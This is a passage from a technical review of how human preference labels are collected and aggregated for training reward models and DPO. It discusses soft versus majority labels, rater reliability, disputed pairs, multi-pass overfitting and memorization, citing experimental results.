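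The evidence from reward models is less direct. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) used existing reward models to simulate raters. They first kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, then kept rater quality constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. As errors increased, Bradley-Terry reward models lost more performance than ordinary classifiers did, and they outperformed the classifiers only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

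Three raters per pair could bring InstructGPT's labeling error rate from 16% to 7%, below that 10% mark, but only if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. The simulated raters in Sun and colleagues' experiments made most of their mistakes on closely matched responses, where a majority vote corrects fewer errors. Sun and colleagues never collected a second label for a pair, so their experiments don't show whether more accurate labels would make up for having fewer pairs.

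Two other results suggest when more pairs can compensate for poor labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that larger reward models kept improving along the predicted curve when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, although the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their Skywork training data, performance barely changed, while curated pairs steadily improved it. More pairs average out random errors but not errors that consistently favour the wrong kind of response, and a second rater who shares the same bias won't correct those either.

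### How public datasets use several raters

Public datasets differ in how much their raters overlap. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which raters score single responses from 0 to 4. Its successor, HelpSteer3, contains comparisons, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined agreement between the raters who made them. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM.

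| Dataset | Rater overlap | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Up to five scores per response, of which the three closest are kept | About 1,000 |
| HelpSteer3 | Several judgments per pair | – |
| MultiPref | Four judgments on each of 10,461 pairs | 227; two experts and two crowdworkers per pair |
| PRISM | No planned overlap | Median of 6 conversations each |
| Community Alignment | At least ten raters on 2,582 prompts, fewer on the rest | Median of 26 conversations each |

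Of these datasets, MultiPref is the best suited to studying why raters disagree, because four votes per pair can show when opinion is evenly split. Community Alignment has enough votes on some prompts to estimate what share of people prefer each response. It also has more judgments per person than PRISM, which makes individual tastes easier to learn.

In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The later figure describes the labels that remain and is weak evidence of how often people agree, because quality control removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest scores for each response. Keeping the three closest of five votes on a yes-or-no question would produce perfect agreement even if every rater tossed a coin, because at least three votes always match.

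A similar mistake in an audit is to check a combined label against the votes that produced it. In HelpSteer3, that check gave 100% agreement on all non-tie labels. A fair test leaves out one rater's vote, combines the others, and checks whether the result predicts the missing vote.

Researchers could also use MultiPref to test relabelling directly. After splitting the data by prompt, they could train one reward model on a single random vote for each of 8,000 pairs and another on all four votes for each of 2,000 pairs, so that both use 8,000 judgments. They could then compare the models on the remaining pairs.

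### One rater by default, with a small overlapping subset

For training data, the best default is to collect one judgment per pair, spread over many raters, and to have several people judge a random subset. With a budget of 12,000 labels, four raters could judge each of 300 pairs, leaving 10,800 labels for other pairs. If raters agree about 72.6% of the time, this subset would measure the agreement rate to within about three percentage points. About 34 of the 300 pairs would split two to two if the same share of raters held the minority view on every pair, compared with about 62 if opinion were evenly divided on half of the pairs. According to the effective sample size formula, this design provides about 6% less information than 12,000 unrelated pairs judged once each.

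The measured agreement then shows whether a second judgment is worth buying more widely. With $c$ again standing for the cost of a new prompt and its responses, expressed in judgments, a second judgment gives more information for the money than a new pair if

$$c > \frac{2r}{1-r}, \qquad r = 2a - 1$$

The threshold is 0.7 judgments at 63% agreement, 1.6 at 72.6%, and 3 at 80%. One rater is therefore usually enough for prompts from a product's logs, but several can be worthwhile for expert-written prompts.

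If the subset shows mostly mistakes, the builder can also recheck selected pairs. Sheng and colleagues compared ways of choosing which examples to relabel when raters were right 60% of the time. Relabelling every example in turn gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, while choosing those with high uncertainty in both the votes and the model's predictions gave 79.5%. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise found selective rechecking more effective than random rechecking. The builder shouldn't select pairs only by how evenly the votes are split, because that would miss pairs on which the first few raters all made the same mistake. The builder should also leave rechecked pairs out of the agreement estimate, since they are harder than average.

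Multiple raters can't judge the same comparison when the raters are a product's users, each judging responses to their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes detecting inattentive users by showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, someone who chooses it only 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. This takes many judgments per user, because after 20 comparisons the standard error of a user's rate is still about 11 percentage points. The method can also misclassify attentive users as inattentive if they prefer the weaker model's style.

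## Combining conflicting judgments of the same comparison

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, the dataset builder has to turn their votes into a training target, and the method affects what the model learns about the pair. Suppose three raters prefer response A and one prefers B. The builder can record A as the winner, use the share of votes as the target, enter all four votes as separate rows, or leave the pair out.

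### Four ways to use a 3–1 vote

Write $d$ for A's score minus B's. With a majority label, the loss and its derivative are

$$L(d) = -\log\sigma(d), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - 1$$

The vote for B has no effect, and the derivative is negative for every $d$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Only other comparisons, a penalty on large scores, or the end of training stop the gap from growing.

A soft label uses the share of votes, 0.75, as the target:

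$$L(d) = -0.75\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\log\sigma(-d), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - 0.75$$

The loss is now lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. The odds $e^d$ are then 3 to 1, so the gap $d$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Training moves both smaller and larger gaps toward this value.

Entering the four votes as separate rows gives a total loss of $-3\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, four times the soft-label loss. The best gap is still 1.10, but the pair has four times the weight of a pair with one vote. This matters only if the number of votes varies across the dataset, because pairs with more raters then get more weight. At InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, four votes carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so a weight of four is probably too high.

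Leaving out a pair with conflicting judgments can make a reward model more overconfident than majority labels do, because the model also learns from similar pairs. Suppose 75% of people prefer A-type responses to B-type responses in each of many similar pairs, and four raters judge each pair. The table shows the reward gap that a model would learn if it gave all these pairs the same gap.

| Treatment | Learned gap | Predicted share preferring A |
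|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, or all votes as rows | 1.10 | 75% |
| Majority labels, leaving out 2–2 ties | 2.68 | 94% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 4.39 | 99% |

If four annotators vote independently and each has a 75% chance of preferring A, a unanimous vote for A is 81 times as likely as one for B ($0.75^4 / 0.25^4$), so keeping only unanimous pairs hides nearly all the dissent. Soft labels, which record the fraction of votes for A, match the true 75% only on average. A pair with a 4–0 vote still gets a label of 1, and this overestimate has to be offset by split votes on similar pairs.

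### The same vote in DPO

For DPO, $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio replaces the score gap. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) gives the soft-label loss in this form:

$$L = -0.75\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\right) - 0.25\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(B)}{q(A)}\right)$$

As before, $q$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The loss is lowest when $q(A)/q(B) = 3^{1/\beta}$. A majority label has no finite optimum. Four separate rows again give the same optimum as the averaged label, with four times the weight. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also averages several raters' votes to get the target. With only one vote per pair, its loss equals the standard DPO loss.

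With $\beta = 1$, training would multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would multiply the ratio by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. A fully trained model that initially wrote A and B equally often would then almost never write B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it. Soft labels therefore preserve the raters' split in the implied scores but not in how often the language model writes each response.

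Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this drift toward the majority in *No Preference Left Behind*. They took survey answers on global issues from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa and had GPT-3.5 write responses expressing each opinion. The opinions in the chosen responses followed each country's survey results, while those in the rejected responses were random. During DPO training, the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew for the most common opinions but was negative and kept falling for the least common ones.

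They also measured how far the models' opinions were from the survey results, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B. The smaller GPT-2 Large followed the same pattern.

| Country | After imitating examples | After DPO | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
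| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO would favour the majority here even if it fitted the data perfectly, although Yao and colleagues attribute the effect to conflicting pairs, whose loss terms can cancel each other out. In one of their examples, 56% of people held one opinion and 8% held another, a ratio of 7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best fit would multiply the probability of the common opinion relative to the rarer one by $7^{10}$, or about 280 million.

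Their own method has the model choose an opinion before it writes a response. One part of the loss matches the chosen opinions to the survey results, and the other applies DPO to the responses, conditioned on the chosen opinion. The method also worked on film reviews, with star ratings in place of opinions. But ordinary preference datasets don't record the opinion behind a vote, so anyone applying the method to them would have to infer it.

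### How soft labels perform

Classification experiments mostly support soft labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on three datasets with many raters per item. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the raters' votes on all three, reducing KL divergence by 13%, 16% and 32%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the logical inference dataset and barely changed on the other two.

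A training program can also use individual votes without giving a pair extra weight. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) kept one row per image and changed its label between passes, either by cycling through the votes or by drawing one at random. Random draws give the same loss as soft labels on average. With about 50 votes per image, changing labels gave about the same results as soft labels and much better calibration than majority labels. With only five votes, it worked slightly better than soft labels.

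Drawing a new label from the votes on each pass requires many passes, and the paper's models trained for 200. Drawing a label once and keeping it for 50 passes made predictions much worse. Reward models usually train for a single pass, which would use only one of the four votes on each pair, so soft labels are the better choice for them.

The results for reward models are more mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, which contains human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.25.

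| Training data | Label | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better predictions of human preferences on both measures, but the MultiPref model with majority labels was more accurate on RewardBench. Three of the four models had a worse Brier score on PPE-P than a constant prediction of 50%, so soft labels reduced overconfidence without eliminating it. Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning. When they trained a language model with the majority-label reward model, its scores from a separate reward model soon fell. They report no such early decline with soft labels.

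### Reward models on disputed pairs

A reward model trained on every vote should, in theory, predict small reward gaps between the responses in disputed pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses, unless all of them reported ties or only slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. Raters had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

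To find out why, three of the authors labelled 50 disputed pairs from each dataset with possible causes. One pair could have several.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
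| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Some MultiPref disputes were also about refusals, such as whether to refuse an unsafe request or how to word the refusal.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every vote. Both kinds of model favoured one response in disputed pairs about as strongly as in agreed ones. Models trained to predict HelpSteer2's numerical ratings showed some difference. With combined ratings, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 for agreed pairs, 1.22 for disputed pairs and 0.86 for agreed ties.

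They also tested whether a small gap identifies a disputed pair, using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more contentious than a random undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote. Training on every vote lowered the model's confidence on both disputed and agreed pairs. On agreed pairs, the average predicted probability of the preferred response fell from 79% to 67%.

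A likely reason for the failure is that a single score gap can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. The best gap is zero when everyone finds two answers equally good, and also when half strongly prefer a short answer and half a long one. A reward model also has to predict the split from the text, which may be difficult even with the right loss. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-based model at identifying comments that divided raters, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

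*Artificial Hivemind* also found that model scores matched human scores less closely on disputed pairs. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.246 over all 500 pairs but only 0.108 over the 325 most disputed. Part of that drop may not be due to the model, because average human scores probably vary less when raters are divided, and less variation lowers the correlation.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

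A reward model can distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who disagree by predicting both the average score people would give each response and how much those scores would vary. Zhang and colleagues assume that both responses' scores follow normal distributions. A difference of up to 0.5 between the scores counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the model so that the share of raters it predicts for each answer fits the actual votes.

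Suppose the difference between two responses averages zero across raters. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 3, only 13% will call a tie, and 62% will strongly prefer one response or the other. Developers who keep only the winner of each comparison cannot tell these cases apart.

This method raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual votes as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy. An earlier version of the mean-and-spread model, which learned only from which response won, had an AUROC of 0.549 and an accuracy of 53% on MultiPref. The best of these methods can help a builder choose pairs for closer inspection, but they are too unreliable to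 identify disputed pairs automatically.

Fang and colleagues tackle the case where the dataset contains only winners. With mean $r$ and spread $s$ for each response, their model predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. For example, a 75% preference fits means 0.95 apart with spreads of 1, but also means 9.5 apart with spreads of 10. Adding a constant to every mean makes no difference either. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the scale.

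Their solution adds two fixed quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, called anchors. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response's quality exceeds each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the response's mean is 1 and its spread is 2. If the chance of exceeding the first threshold were 97.7%, the mean would still be 1 but the spread would be 1. The training loss is the usual soft-label loss plus a term for placing each response below, between or above the thresholds.

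Preference datasets rarely include such quality labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with an existing Skywork reward model or with one of two DeepSeek language models, then set the thresholds at two quantiles of the scores. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
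|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

With half the anchor labels, the models still outperformed nearly all the baselines. The anchors helped less with human preferences. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors was 58.2% accurate, while the ordinary soft-label model reached 59.3%.

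The gains may not come from a better estimate of disagreement. The anchors gave these models quality judgments from a strong AI system, which the baselines didn't get. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same quality labels would be a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include one. The ambiguity of scale is also a weak explanation, because rescaling every mean and spread doesn't change which response has the higher mean or the larger spread. Each anchor label comes from one AI-generated score, so it has no information about how people's opinions differ.

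Fang and colleagues also used the spread to choose among several responses. They ranked responses by a lower quantile instead of the mean, such as $r - 1.28\,s$ for the 10th percentile. Lower quantiles selected responses that another reward model scored higher. But this rule penalizes any response that divides people, including one that most would love and a few would hate, so it may not suit a builder who wants to preserve minority tastes.

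### Modelling each rater's reliability

Another approach keeps a single verdict per pair but gives reliable raters more influence. In the simplest version, described by Liu, Shi and Sun, each rater has one number that multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. A high number means the rater nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, and zero means the rater chooses at random. But one number can't describe someone who judges code well and poetry badly.

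Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a more detailed model. They assume that each pair has a hidden true verdict $t$, which is A, B or a tie. For each rater $j$, the model estimates the probability $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ of voting $y$ when the true verdict is $t$. With $\pi_t$ for how common each verdict is, the probability of a verdict given the votes on a pair is

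$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

The algorithm alternates between estimating the verdicts from the raters' reliability and estimating their reliability from the verdicts, until the estimates settle. This can overturn a 3–1 vote. Ignoring ties, if the three raters who chose A are right 60% of the time and the one who chose B is right 90% of the time, B is the better response with a probability of 73%. The votes for A multiply the odds in its favor by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, while the vote for B multiplies the odds in B's favor by 9.

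Huang and colleagues drop pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and give the others more weight when reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters and the simplest setting, a pair with a 3–1 split gets about two thirds of the weight of a unanimous one. Its label is still A or B, so the loss keeps pushing the gap up, but less strongly.

They tested the method with two language models, two datasets and three training methods. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all twelve combinations, and win rates on ArenaHard rose in ten. The table shows the contribution of each part of the method for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on MultiPref.

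| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated verdicts only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated verdicts, which also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out disputed pairs rather than from knowing which raters to trust. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about brought a smaller gain. A control that dropped the same number of pairs based on the votes alone would help separate the two explanations.

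The method also needs enough votes from each rater. Many of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 had no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list instead, but votes in the same position may not come from the same person.

### Errors or different values

Huang and colleagues model dissent as error, although they say the hidden verdict needn't be objectively correct. This makes most sense for questions of fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives the example of DeepMind asking raters whether a response broke rules such as a ban on financial advice. If four people check a response against such a rule, the majority is probably right, and a rater who often misses violations should count for less. Treating dissent as error is also practical because a chatbot usually has to give one answer.

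Inconsistent raters, like those in the study of chatbot memory, are further evidence for this view. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts, but they inferred these causes by reading the responses. So a rater who chose at random between a long and a short answer would look like someone with a preference about length.

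Others see disagreement as information to keep. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their votes, which a majority label misrepresents. Random error also poorly explains the pairs where raters strongly prefer opposite responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are most common when two responses are about equally good, so raters should report only slight preferences on those pairs. Always deciding strongly disputed pairs by majority vote overrules people with less common tastes every time.

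The majority label also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority labels of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref. The two groups' labels differed on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on how they were counted, but produced the same ranking of the six language models. Differences between rater groups can therefore change many of the labels a reward model is trained on even when they don't change the ranking.

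For most preference data, soft labels are the better default. They let errors average out without hiding a consistent minority view, and a builder who keeps the individual votes can still switch methods later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this to a court that issues a majority ruling and also records the dissent. Reliability models work better when the question has a right answer and each rater has judged many pairs.

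A builder who wants the chatbot itself to reflect the range of opinion needs more than soft labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes using several reward models, chosen so that the share of them preferring a response matches the share of raters who do. For the 3–1 pair, three of four equally weighted reward models would prefer A and one would prefer B. The builder would then train a separate language model with each reward model and pick one at random for each conversation, so a quarter of conversations would follow the minority's preference. A small set of reward models can provably approximate the votes well, although finding a perfect match is computationally hard. The drawback is that the builder must train and run several language models.

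### What pooled votes can't reveal

Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that no method can always recover the average scores of two kinds of raters from their pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Any method's error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two kinds of raters, even if the method may add a constant to all its scores.

The proof uses two populations that produce the same votes. In the first, everyone scores B higher than A by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so A wins one third of the time. In the second, half the raters have a very strong preference for B and the other half a mild preference for A. This is one version of the example:

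| | B's score minus A's | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1, all raters | 0.69 | 33.3% |
| Population 2, first half | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Population 2, second half | −0.69 | 66.6% |
| Population 2, average | 3.11 | 33.3% |

A method that uses only the fact that A wins a third of the time must give the same answer for both populations, but the correct average gap is 0.69 in one and 3.11 in the other. This difference can be made arbitrarily large by strengthening the first half's preference and slightly adjusting the second half's to keep A's overall win rate at a third.

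The theorem matters less if the average score isn't the right goal. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a gap of 6.91 almost always chooses B, but she doesn't necessarily care ten times as much as a rater with a gap of 0.69. The proof also uses only two responses, and Procaccia and colleagues note that comparisons among enough responses can sometimes reveal the separate groups.

Asking the same people again would also distinguish the two populations. If each judgment is independent, raters in the first would repeat their choice 56% of the time, and those in the second 78% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends a similar check for preference data in general, to estimate how much of the variation is noise.

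## Repeated training passes and what reward models memorize

Most developers train reward models for a single pass over the comparisons, because raters' choices are partly random and later passes let the model memorize that randomness too.

Suppose 75% of people prefer the A-type response in each of many similar pairs, and one rater judges each pair. In the first pass every row is new, so the reward model's best prediction is a 75% probability for A, which gives an average loss of 0.56. In later passes it can lower the loss by recognizing individual rows, including the quarter in which B won. If it learns to give every recorded winner a probability of 95%, the training loss drops to 0.05. But if new raters judged the same pairs, the loss on their choices would be 1.16, and the model would agree with 62.5% of those choices instead of 75%. Predictions on new pairs worsen less, by an amount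 that depends on how closely the pairs resemble the memorized ones.

### Reward models trained for more than one pass

Several developers have tried longer training and gone back to one pass. Nvidia trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, and got the best results from a single pass. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also used one pass, because preference datasets are small relative to the models' capacity.

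Cohere reports the worst outcome in *Command A* (2025), which describes its language model of that name. Its reward models memorized heavily, and their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trains in two stages:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 4 million lower-quality samples | About 350,000 high-quality samples |
| Labels | From a group of reward models | From the strength of human preferences, a group of reward models, or fixed values |
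| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |

The second stage trains the model further without repeating the first stage's data. Anyone copying this schedule should check for duplicates across the two stages, since the model would train twice on any comparison that appears in both. The labels also limit memorization. Cohere uses a target of 0.999 instead of 1 for its most trusted pairs, which makes the optimal score gap about 6.9 points instead of infinite.

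Cohere gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't say which settings produced it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of passes more systematically and found that a second pass often helped. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The table shows average scores for reward models built on two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Tulu data contains 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contains 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

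| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two of their reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so only the gains of about three points in the first two rows are clearly larger than chance variation. At the highest learning rate, every extra pass lowered the score. Cohere's first stage peaked at twice that rate, so the learning rate may explain part of the collapse, although Cohere's much larger batches make the rates hard to compare.

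RewardBench 2 tests whether a response is correct, safe or on topic, not whether people prefer it. Malik and colleagues also tested some of their reward models on the human preferences in PPE-P and in two practical uses, picking the best of 16 responses and guiding reinforcement learning. In each row below, only the number of passes changes.

| Passes and training data | RewardBench 2 | PPE-P | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
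|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2, Tulu and Skywork | 64.8 → 68.7 | 61.9 → 61.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| 1 to 2, Skywork | 65.6 → 66.7 | 61.0 → 61.1 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| 2 to 3, Tulu, lowest rate | 60.0 → 59.9 | 62.6 → 60.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| 1 to 3, Tulu, highest rate | 55.6 → 49.8 | 62.5 → 59.5 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |

A second training pass left agreement with human preferences unchanged, while both schedules with a third pass lowered it by two or three points. Reinforcement learning results barely changed, even with the reward model that lost almost six points on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues conclude that extra passes don't inherently hurt later training. The figures support that conclusion for two passes, but they come from only a few pairs of runs.

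The training labels may matter as much as the learning rate. GPT-4o is probably more consistent than a crowd of raters, so its labels contain less random noise for a reward model to memorize. Results are worse on human comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two human datasets and found that validation accuracy was highest after one pass. By the end of the third pass, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

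The type of reward model could also make a difference. *RLBFF* (2025) limited Bradley-Terry models to one pass because earlier work had found overfitting beyond that, but trained generative reward models, which answer "yes" or "no", for three passes. It reports no comparison of different numbers of passes for either type.

An older proposal, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), makes repeated passes safer by moving each label toward the model's own prediction after every pass. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the next pass might use 0.8. A pair with many judgments strongly influences the model, so the model's predictions soon match the votes and the pair's labels stay informative. A pair with one judgment barely affects the model, so its label drifts toward an even split before the model can memorize it.

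One pass is still the best default for human comparisons. A second pass is worth testing at a low learning rate, particularly if the labels are consistent, but none of the evidence here supports a third.

### Extra passes in DPO

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings. With DPO, every model's win rate against its starting version rose for the first few passes and then fell substantially.

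The DPO loss can keep improving during this decline because it depends only on how much the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Training can halve the chosen response's probability and still lower the loss if it cuts the rejected response's probability further, say to an eighth of its original value. The probability that both lose goes to responses that nobody compared. Further passes widen the gap between the two known responses without constraining the others.

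Barla and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the dataset into two or three parts and training a model on each. To generate text, they combine the models by using the lowest probability any of them gives each possible next token, so a response that only one model has learned to favour stays unlikely. With enough parts, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling, but with too many, results got worse on two of the models because each part was too small. The builder should remove faulty copies before dividing the data, because two models could otherwise memorize the same verdict from different parts, which would weaken the method.

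Repeated passes of DPO did no harm in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), where models wrote pairs of forecasts and the actual outcome decided which was better. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth pass for one 14-billion-parameter model and the fourth for another. Outcomes involve luck, but they don't depend on who judged the pair, and forecasting is a narrower task than writing a good response to any request. The result shows that DPO can benefit from several passes, but it is a weak reason to expect the same from rater judgments.

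### Measuring memorization in a reward model

A reward model that gets a training comparison right may have memorized it, or the comparison may simply be easy. Verhoeven and colleagues separate the two with counterfactual memorization. For each comparison, they take the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice, and compare runs that trained on it with runs that didn't:

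$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

If the average probability is 0.95 when the comparison is in the training data and 0.93 when it isn't, the score is 0.02, and training on the comparison made little difference. If the second probability is 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the reward model got the comparison right only because it had trained on it.

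The same reward model was trained on 25 subsets of each dataset, with every comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five. PRISM provided 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 raters, and the English part of Community Alignment used in the study provided 137,000 from about 770. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, and training changed only added parameters, about 2% of the total. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave scores that correlated strongly with the 1B model's and showed slightly more memorization.

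Each subset included either all of a rater's comparisons or none of them. This prevents a rater's tastes from leaking into the held-out data, but it also means the score measures the effect of a rater's whole contribution on one comparison. In Community Alignment, each rater's pick from four responses supplies three comparisons, so leaving out one also leaves out the other two, along with everything else that rater judged. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that this design could confuse differences between raters with differences between comparisons, but think this is unlikely because scores varied much more within raters than between them.

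Most comparisons had a high probability whether or not they were in the training data, and high memorization scores were rare. To find out what the memorized comparisons had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by features such as length, tone and whether it complied with the request. They then trained a small neural network to predict the scores from these features and information about the raters and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. The table gives the average size of each feature group's effect on the two parts of the score.

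| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, in training | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Information about the rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

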